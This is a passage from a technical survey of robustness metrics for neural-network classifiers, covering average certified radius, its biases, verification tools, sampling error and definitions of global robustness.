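| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always has the larger average safe radius, even though it misclassifies half of the images and the other classifier gets them all right.

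The infinite radius is partly an artefact of the formula, which allows pixel values to grow without limit. No two MNIST images are more than √784 = 28 apart under L2. If we cap each radius at 28, the constant classifier's average is about 2.8 when a tenth of the images have its label, which is still very large for a useless classifier.

The second argument also applies to useful classifiers. The radius grows slowly with the vote share p when the vote is close and very fast when it is almost unanimous. At σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from below one half to 0.76 on another. Sun and colleagues calculate that a tiny increase in p can add over 1,000 times as much to the radius near p = 1 as near p = 0.5. Below one half, an increase adds nothing unless it takes p past one half. Developers who want a high average therefore have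 a reason to perfect the classifier's results on easy images and give up on the hard ones. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system trained this way could have a high average and never learn to recognise certain faces.

The cut-off at one half is a property of the simple formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also describes a formula that uses the vote share of the second-placed label:

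R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If the winner has 40 percent of the votes and the runner-up 10 percent, this formula gives a radius of 0.51σ, while the simple formula gives none. An average of these radii would include positive values for some images that the usual average counts as zero, but near-unanimous votes would still have a disproportionate effect.

### Training for a high average

To test whether this bias affects real training methods, Sun and colleagues compared them with plain training on noisy images. They then built their own method to exploit the bias. It drops images from the training set if the network still gets too few votes on them after a warm-up period. It shows the network easy images more often, and it replaces random noise with nearby noise of the same length that fools the network. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the results were:

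| Training method | Average certified radius | Labelled correctly | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

Plain training is best at the two smallest radii and worst at the others. Sun and colleagues' method has the highest average radius and the lowest accuracy.

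The method's lead over CAT-RS is clear only at σ = 1.0, where its average radius was 0.844 against 0.815. At σ = 0.25 the paper reports 0.564 against 0.562, but the mean of three runs with different random seeds was 0.561. On ImageNet, the method was slightly behind the best existing one at all three noise levels, though it achieved between 85 and 97 percent of that method's gain over plain training. This is enough for the paper's point, since the method is not designed to be robust on the whole range of images.

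Their tests of the separate steps support the argument less well. At σ = 0.5, dropping the hard images without the other two steps left accuracy almost the same, at 68.4 percent, and raised the share of certified images at every radius in the table. Using only the adversarial noise lowered accuracy to 63.4 percent. At σ = 1.0, either step alone lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. Ignoring hard images during training therefore does not always make the network worse on them, and some of the loss has another cause.

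The mean can also be defended on the grounds that every additional 0.1 of certified radius counts the same, whichever image it belongs to, and the vote share is only used to obtain the radius. Someone who cares about how long an attack a classifier can withstand may see raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 as a real gain. The objection to the mean is stronger when attacks longer than some limit are irrelevant, because certificates beyond that limit then raise the average without making the classifier safer.

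### What Sun and colleagues propose instead

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each one, provided everyone uses the same number of copies and the same confidence level. A developer who needs protection up to a radius of 0.5 can then look up the accuracy there.

If the number of copies varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares over the test set, estimated from many copies. Anyone can then calculate the certified accuracy for a smaller number without running the network again. For their CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 0.5 from 100 copies at 99 percent confidence requires a vote share of at least 0.81, which the network reaches on 31.6 percent of the images. With 100,000 copies at 99.9 percent confidence, it certifies 36.5 percent at the same radius.

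One network counts as better than another only if more of its images exceed each vote share from 0.5 to 1. This criterion often can't rank two networks. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues list only one strict ordering among seven training methods: CAT-RS beats SmoothMix. An average always produces a ranking, which helps explain its popularity, but for most of these pairs, which method is better depends on which radii matter to the user.

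### How much of the criticism applies to pixel counts

Random ablation can certify a radius of at most 34 pixels for an ImageNet photograph with k = 1,000 visible pixels. The table compares random ablation's certificates, calculated from Levine and Feizi's formula, with L2 radii for the same share of the vote.

| Share of votes | L2 radius, σ = 1 | Certified pixels, random ablation |
|---|---|---|
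| 60% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 25 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 33 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 34 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 34 |

Raising the vote share from 99 to 99.99 percent increases the L2 radius by 60 percent but adds only one pixel to the L0 certificate. Where k is small compared with the number of pixels d, the L0 certificate is approximately

−(d/k) × ln(1.5 − p),

and its slope only doubles between p = 0.5 and p = 1. The slope of the L2 radius rises more than a thousandfold. Perfecting the easiest images is therefore a poor way to raise the average under random ablation.

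The number of copies matters less under L0 than under L2. At 95 percent confidence, going from a unanimous vote of 100 copies to one of 10,000 raises the certified L2 radius from 1.89σ to 3.43σ, but raises the L0 radius only from 31 pixels to 34.

An ordinary network has no votes, so the argument about vote shares does not apply to its exact safe radius. But the radius can be as large as the number of pixels, which is 784 on MNIST, and this limit is too high to stop a few images from dominating the average. If one image in 100 had a radius of 784, those images alone would add 7.84 pixels to the average. Capping the radius at the largest attack that matters removes this problem but requires choosing a threshold.

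### Robustness distributions

Bosman and colleagues keep all the individual radii in a robustness distribution, which consists of each image's critical ε, its safe radius under L-infinity. A verifier only checks whether the label holds for one given ε, but an image that is safe at one ε is also safe at every smaller one, so a binary search can halve the range with each check. Eight checks narrow a range from 0 to 0.4 to an interval of less than 0.002.

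An exact verifier can take a long time to produce each answer. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on German traffic signs, the running time limited how precisely Bosman and colleagues could determine the distributions.

Their early results on MNIST looked roughly log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This distribution has a long tail of large radii, which pulls the mean above the median. Suppose the median radius is 0.02 and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. The mean is then 0.033, but 69 percent of the images have a radius below the mean, and about 24 percent have a radius below 0.01. If a second network's radii were also log-normal with the same mean, but their logarithms had a standard deviation of 0.3, fewer than one image in 10,000 would have a radius below 0.01.

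Most of their adversarially trained networks do not fit this shape, so publishing the radii themselves is safer. Adversarial training significantly improved the radii in most cases, on both training and test images.

The individual radii can also be used to compare groups of images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues split the radius distributions of MNIST networks by digit and found significant differences between the classes in most cases. An overall mean can hide such differences. If all ten digits are equally common, and nine have an average radius of 0.05 while the tenth has 0.01, the overall mean is still 0.046.

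### Verifying a test set in groups

Finding a radius for every test image takes many verification runs, and most verifiers start from scratch each time. BaVerLy, the verifier introduced in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), shares part of the work between images. For a fixed L-infinity distance ε, it tries to prove that the network is robust around several images at once.

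BaVerLy analyzes each image separately through the first layers of the network. Images with the same label tend to become more alike in deeper layers, because the network discards details that don't affect the label. From a chosen layer on, BaVerLy encloses the possible values for the whole group and checks them together. Enclosing the input images in one region would not work. Even the two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 under L-infinity, far more than a typical ε, so a region that contains both would also contain many irrelevant images.

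If this check succeeds, every image in the group is robust at ε. If it fails, the solver identifies one image that may not be robust. BaVerLy analyses that image on its own and continues with the rest of the group, reusing results from the failed attempt. It groups images that activate similar sets of neurons, and it learns suitable group sizes during the run.

BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average as verifying the images one by one, and 4.1 times as fast in the best case, which cut the time from 24 hours to 6. Its results are exact for each image, unlike those of methods that save time with looser bounds. DeepTRE's batches instead save time by running many evaluations in parallel, and the result for one image does not help with any other.

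A run of BaVerLy gives the share of robust images at a single ε, but a series of runs can bound the average radius. Suppose that the runs use the distances h, 2h, 3h and so on up to a maximum, and add up the shares of robust images. Then

h × (sum of shares) ≤ average radius, capped at the maximum ≤ h × (sum of shares) + h.

Ten runs, at distances from 0.01 to 0.10, would therefore give the capped average to within 0.01. Each run can skip images that failed at a smaller distance.

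Another way to save time is to use a slow verifier only where a fast one fails. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which the slow verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22 percent of the images. Running a fast verifier first reduced the time to 72 minutes and raised the share to 36 percent. In theory, the slow verifier should have certified every image that the fast one did, but it often failed to finish its calculation. Attacks showed that at most 48 percent of the images were robust, so the true share was between 36 and 48 percent. The same approach works for an average radius if we use the largest lower bound that any verifier has proved for each image.

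### Sampling error

Even exact radii for every test image give only an estimate for the population that the images come from. If the radii have a standard deviation of s and the test set is a random sample of N images, the standard error of the average is s/√N. With a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels and 1,000 images, this is

1.5 / √1000 ≈ 0.05 pixels,

and a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.09 pixels on each side. Halving the error takes 4,000 images. When a tool provides only bounds on each radius, the interval has to start below the average lower bound and end above the average upper bound, so it includes both kinds of uncertainty.

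Comparing two networks on the same images reduces the standard error of the difference in their average radii, because an image that is fragile for one network is often fragile for the other. If both sets of radii have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8, this standard error is 0.03, compared with 0.07 for separate test sets of the same size.

These intervals are reliable only if the sample contains large radii in about the right proportion. Suppose one image in 2,000 has a safe radius of 200 pixels. Such images add 0.1 pixels to the population average, but a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them about 61 percent of the time. When that happens, the sample's standard deviation doesn't show that they are missing.

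Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error that holds for any distribution with known limits. For 1,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 4.3 percent of the range. If the radius can be anything from 0 to 784 pixels, the margin is 34 pixels, which is too wide to be useful. If the radius is capped at six pixels, the margin is 0.26 pixels. A cap therefore also allows a meaningful guarantee about images outside the test set.

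### Averaging over generated images

A generative model can supply as many images as the user wants, which makes the sampling error as small as the computing budget allows. The GREAT Score of Li, Chen and Ho takes this approach and averages a certified quantity over generated images. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) had earlier combined generative models with frequency, severity and the distance to the nearest adversarial example, using several norms and spaces. (It describes severity as the plain average distance with no threshold, which is not how Bastani and colleagues define it.)

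A simple case shows what such an average can guarantee. Suppose that K is a Lipschitz constant for each of the network's scores under L2. If the margin between the intended label's score and its highest rival is m, no change shorter than m/(2K) can flip the label. For n generated images with margins m₁, …, mₙ, the average certificate is

(max(m₁, 0) + … + max(mₙ, 0)) / (2Kn),

where an image with the wrong label counts as zero. This is a lower bound on the average distance to the nearest adversarial example for those n images. With enough of them, it is also a bound for everything the generator produces, up to a small sampling error. It takes one network evaluation per image and no attack, but if the proven value of K is too large, the result is needlessly low.

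The weak point is the step from generated images to real ones. A network will look too robust if the generator produces unusually clear images or leaves out a difficult type. If 90 percent of real images have a radius of 0.20 and the rest have 0.02, the true average is 0.182, but a generator that never produces the second type gives an average of 0.20, no matter how many images it generates.

There is a general limit on the error. Moving from one image to another at distance D can change the distance to the nearest adversarial example by at most D. If the two images have the same label, the second image's nearest attack is also an attack on the first, and reaching it takes at most D more. If their labels differ, each image is itself an adversarial example for the other, so both distances lie between 0 and D. For a set of generated images paired one to one with real ones, it follows that

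|average for generated images − average for real images| ≤ average distance within the pairs.

This bound is useful only if the generated images are closer to their real partners than the radii being measured. That is unlikely for digits, since even the two closest real images in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart under L-infinity. A user who relies on generated images should therefore compare the average with one from a real test set, at least for networks where both are feasible to compute.

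### Weighting images by expected use

A test set of real images can also have the wrong mixture. Reliability engineers describe how often each kind of input occurs in service with an operational profile, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks. For the average safe radius, it means weighting each group of images by its expected share of use:

weighted average = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …,

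where the weights w add up to 1 and each r is the average radius within a group.

Suppose that a traffic-sign classifier has the following radii:

| Conditions | Share of test set | Expected share of use | Average safe radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 50% | 3 pixels |
| Rain | 15% | 20% | 2 pixels |
| Night | 5% | 30% | 1 pixel |

The ordinary average is 2.75 pixels, but the average weighted by expected use is only 2.2.

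The weighting increases the sampling error because a small group of images now has a large influence. If the test set has 1,000 images and each group has a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error rises from about 0.05 to 0.07. Most of this error comes from the 50 night images. Collecting the test images in the same proportions as the expected use would bring the standard error back to about 0.05.

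The profile is also an estimate. If night driving makes up 40 percent of use and daylight 40 percent, the weighted average falls from 2.2 to 2.0, a larger change than the sampling error would suggest. The weights also describe ordinary use, in which nobody chooses images to cause errors. An attacker who can wait for nightfall faces an average radius of 1 pixel, however rarely other people drive at night.

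## Global robustness as a requirement on every input

Every average covered so far describes a collection of inputs from a test set or a generator. Much of the verification literature instead uses "global robustness" for a requirement that must hold for every pair of similar inputs the network could receive. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* and distinguish their definition from Ruan and colleagues' average.

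### Nearby inputs, nearby outputs

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give a formal version. Let Ω be the input space, a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input value, and let N_ℓ be one of the network's outputs. The network is (ε, δ)-globally robust for that output if

for all x and y in Ω: ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε implies |N_ℓ(x) − N_ℓ(y)| ≤ δ.

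Any two inputs in the box that are within ε of each other must give outputs within δ of each other. This requirement suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control systems, where similar readings should not lead to drastically different control actions.

For a classifier, δ limits how much the scores can change, but the label can still change. If every score satisfies the requirement with δ = 0.1, then changing an image by up to ε can shrink the top score's lead by at most 2δ, or 0.2. An image whose top score leads by more than 0.2 therefore keeps its label.

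A classifier whose input is a single number shows how a requirement on every input differs from an average. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label switches from "low" to "high" at 0.5. The safe radius of an input x is its distance from the switch, |x − 0.5|. The average safe radius is 0.25, but the smallest is 0, at the switch. If the label switched at 0.9 instead, the average would rise to 0.41 and the smallest radius would still be 0.

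A test set is unlikely to include an input whose safe radius is exactly zero. Among 100 random inputs, the smallest radius is typically about 0.005, and among 1,000 it is about 0.0005, while the average stays near 0.25.

If a classifier gives input x a score of x for "high" and 1 − x for "low", moving the input by 0.01 changes each score by 0.01. The classifier is therefore (0.01, 0.01)-globally robust, even though the label flips at 0.5.

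### Why no useful classifier can keep its label everywhere

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that no classifier with more than one label can satisfy the requirement that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label.

If one input is labelled A and another B, and we move from the first to the second in steps shorter than ε, the label must change during some step. The two ends of that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, which violates the requirement. Such a sequence of steps exists for every ε above zero if the input space is connected. If inputs could only lie between 0 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 1, the classifier that switches labels at 0.5 would meet the requirement for any ε below 0.2.

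Pixel counts lead to the same result. In the earlier light-or-dark example with four pixels, if the pixels of a white image are turned black one at a time, the label flips at the second or third pixel, depending on how the classifier breaks a tie. The images before and after the flip differ in one pixel, so both have a safe radius of 0. The smallest safe radius under L0 over all possible images is therefore 0 for every classifier that uses more than one label, so it cannot distinguish a good network from a bad one.

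### Exempting uncertain predictions

Label changes usually happen where the network is unsure, so one solution is to apply the requirement only to confident predictions. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduced this version. If the network labels x with confidence above a threshold τ, every input within ε of x must get the same label.

Athavale and colleagues call this the asymmetric definition, because it sets a condition on the confidence at x but not at the other input. They propose a weaker, symmetric definition, which allows two nearby inputs to have different labels unless the network is confident about both. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" with 95 percent confidence, and a small change to the picture makes the label "cat" with 60 percent confidence. If the confidence threshold is 80 percent, the change violates the asymmetric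 definition but not the symmetric one.

A network with one input x and two logits, x and 0, shows the difference between the asymmetric and symmetric definitions. Its confidence reaches 0.75 at x = ln 3, or about 1.10, for one label and at −1.10 for the other. With τ = 0.75, the asymmetric definition holds for ε up to 1.10, the distance from the nearest confident input to x = 0, where the label changes. The symmetric definition holds up to 2.20, the distance between the two confident regions.

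The symmetric definition makes sense if a person reviews uncertain predictions or the system discards them. An attacker can still push a confident prediction below the threshold without violating the definition, which could matter if many cases then need review.

Both definitions depend on the scale of the logits, which does not affect the safe radius. If we multiply the logits in this example by 10, every label and every safe radius stays the same, but the network reaches a confidence of 0.75 at 0.11. The asymmetric definition then holds only for ε up to 0.11. If we instead divide a network's logits by a large enough number, no prediction on a bounded input space reaches the threshold, so the network meets the requirement without becoming more robust.

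A proof is therefore informative only if some input reaches the threshold. Kresse and colleagues looked for such an input after each of their fairness checks, which use the same method as their robustness checks. They also searched for the lowest threshold at which no violating pair exists, which gives each network a number instead of a yes or no. Their networks consist of logic gates, so they suit solvers for true-or-false formulas.

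### Comparing two copies of the network

When a verifier checks a single image, the image and its label are fixed and only the altered image varies. Under a global requirement both inputs vary, and only a pair of inputs can violate it. The verifier therefore runs two copies of the same network, one on x and one on y, and searches for a violating pair within ε of each other. Computer scientists call such a requirement a two-safety property.

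Analysing the two copies of a network separately gives loose bounds on how much their outputs can differ. Athavale and colleagues feed the same input to two copies of a network with two hidden neurons. The outputs are identical, but subtracting one copy's approximate output range from the other's gives a possible difference of anything from −1 to 1.

Their tool, TwoSafe, avoids this by tracking the difference through the network directly. It represents sets of values as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre and several fixed directions, and contains every point reached from the centre by moving along each direction by between −1 and 1 times its length. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. A ReLU unit that could be on or off needs an approximation, which adds a direction for the error. TwoSafe tracks one zonotope for each copy and a third, the differential zonotope, for the difference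 between them. In the example with identical inputs, the difference starts at 0 and stays there.

For inputs that may differ, the starting zonotopes have to include every allowed pair and no others. For a value between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, TwoSafe uses

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b,

y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, and the other two let them drift apart by at most 0.1. For example, a = −1, b = −1 and c = 1 give the pair 0 and 0.1.

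At the output, TwoSafe uses linear programs to check whether any pair could violate the requirement. If it can't rule out a violation but doesn't find a real one, it halves the range of a, b or c and repeats the analysis on each half. Splitting the input space instead would be unsafe, because the analysis would miss pairs with one input on each side of the split.

### Verified networks and running times

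The 2024 method handled only networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons. The table shows results for ε = 0.001 with a two-hour limit. The networks predict bar exam results, classify particles at CERN, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu), and recognise a person's activity from sensor data.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Threshold τ | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric | 2024 method, asymmetric |
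|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.3 s | 2.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.8 | Timed out | 58 s | False alarm |
| Particles | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.7 s | 38 s | False alarm |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 1.9 hours | 1.8 hours | Timed out |
| Activity | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s | Out of memory |

The largest network was among the fastest to verify, so the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Its developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to help verification. TwoSafe proved every result for this network without splitting, while the ACAS Xu proof at the lowest symmetric threshold, 0.6, took 168,798 splits.

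These proofs cover very small changes. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is a two-thousandth of the range. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9, TwoSafe proved the symmetric requirement in 11 seconds but timed out on the asymmetric one. At τ = 0.6, it found a real violation of the symmetric requirement.

The ACAS Xu result covers only the part of the input space where the first input is between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. Athavale and colleagues also found no input in that region that reaches the confidence threshold, so the property may hold there only because there are no inputs to which it applies.

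Fukuda and colleagues tested larger networks, with 305 to 9,518 neurons, against the (ε, δ) definition. Their tool, SABRE, also tracks differences between two copies of the network. When its bounds are too loose, it picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, depending on which copy's input to that neuron is larger. An existing verifier, RaVeN, settled 115 of their 817 problems, and SABRE settled another 204, for a total of 39 percent.

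For the image networks, however, the "input space" was a small box around one image. Each pixel's value could change by at most 12/256, about 5 percent of the range. The verifier compared all nearby pairs of inputs inside that box, which covers more than a check around one fixed image but far less than a check of all images.

### Networks that can refuse to answer

A network can also meet a global requirement by not classifying inputs near a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, written ⊥, which the network returns whenever it cannot certify its own prediction.

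The certificate works like the Lipschitz certificate for generated images in the previous section, except that it has a separate bound, L_ji, on how fast the gap between the scores of labels j and i can change. If j is the predicted label, the network certifies it against changes of L2 length up to ε when

N_j(x) − N_i(x) > ε × L_ji for every other label i.

In the one-input example, the scores are x and 1 − x, so the gap between them changes at a rate of 2. For ε = 0.05, the network rejects inputs from 0.45 to 0.55, a tenth of the input range, and certifies the rest. Two certified inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, because the gap has to fall from above εL to below −εL between them.

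Multiplying one number per layer gives the bound L. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change, and ReLU never stretches a change, so it doesn't raise the bound. If two layers have norms of 2 and 1.5, and the last step can change the gap by at most 1.2 times the change it receives, then L is 3.6. At ε = 0.3, the predicted label needs a lead of more than 1.08. This calculation often gives needlessly high bounds for ordinary networks, so Leino and colleagues train the network to keep its certified region large.

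After this one-off calculation, certifying a prediction takes only a few comparisons and no search over pairs of inputs. The certificates also give L2 radii that a user could average over a test set. By the earlier √t rule, a radius of 1.58 covers any change to two greyscale pixels, but a radius of 0.3 does not cover every change to even a single pixel.

### Certificates that were wrong

The mathematics is sound, but in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues published.

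The most serious one made the program underestimate L for layers with very small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two steps cancel out, so the network behaved as before, but the computed bounds became tiny. The program reported that 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Attacks within that distance succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online and mislead anyone who checked it with this program.

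The second flaw was that the program certified any prediction whose scores were all equal, although such an input lies exactly on a boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such an input. The third flaw was a rounding error that turned L into 0 for extremely small weights, so every prediction was certified.

Even without these errors, the program's method for computing operator norms was unsafe. It approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches the norm from above, and wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code.

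On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, the new certifier certified 95.74 percent of the test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the older program, so the older program's flaws made little difference for a network that nobody had tampered with. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, and each prediction then took about 8 milliseconds. The new certifier handles only simple fully connected networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes exact arithmetic in the network, while real networks round their results.

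### The case for each definition

A universal requirement covers every input, including new ones, rare ones and ones an attacker has chosen, so nobody has to guess which inputs will arrive. An average gives no such guarantee. In the one-input example, the average of 0.25 is correct, but the next input could be 0.5001, with a radius of 0.0001. Athavale and colleagues consider global guarantees a precondition for properly certifying networks in security-critical systems.

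The requirement also covers inputs that may never occur. The activity network's input space contains every combination of 561 sensor values, but a person wearing the sensors could probably produce only a small part of them. One violating pair among the rest is enough to fail the network. Likewise, an image classifier could fail because of two pictures of random static, even if it is very stable on photographs.

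An average over realistic data is more useful for choosing between networks. It can distinguish two networks that both fail a universal requirement, and a tool can bound it for networks too large for a global proof. Universal requirements can also rank networks, by the largest ε or the lowest confidence threshold for which a proof succeeds, but the worst pair of inputs then determines each network's rank.

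Networks that refuse uncertain inputs need both a global guarantee and measurements on realistic data. The guarantee holds for every input, but a network that always refused would also satisfy it, so a user has to measure how often the network answers. At ε = 0.141, Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12 percent of a CIFAR-10 network's predictions, and only 35.95 percent of the test images were both certified and correctly classified.
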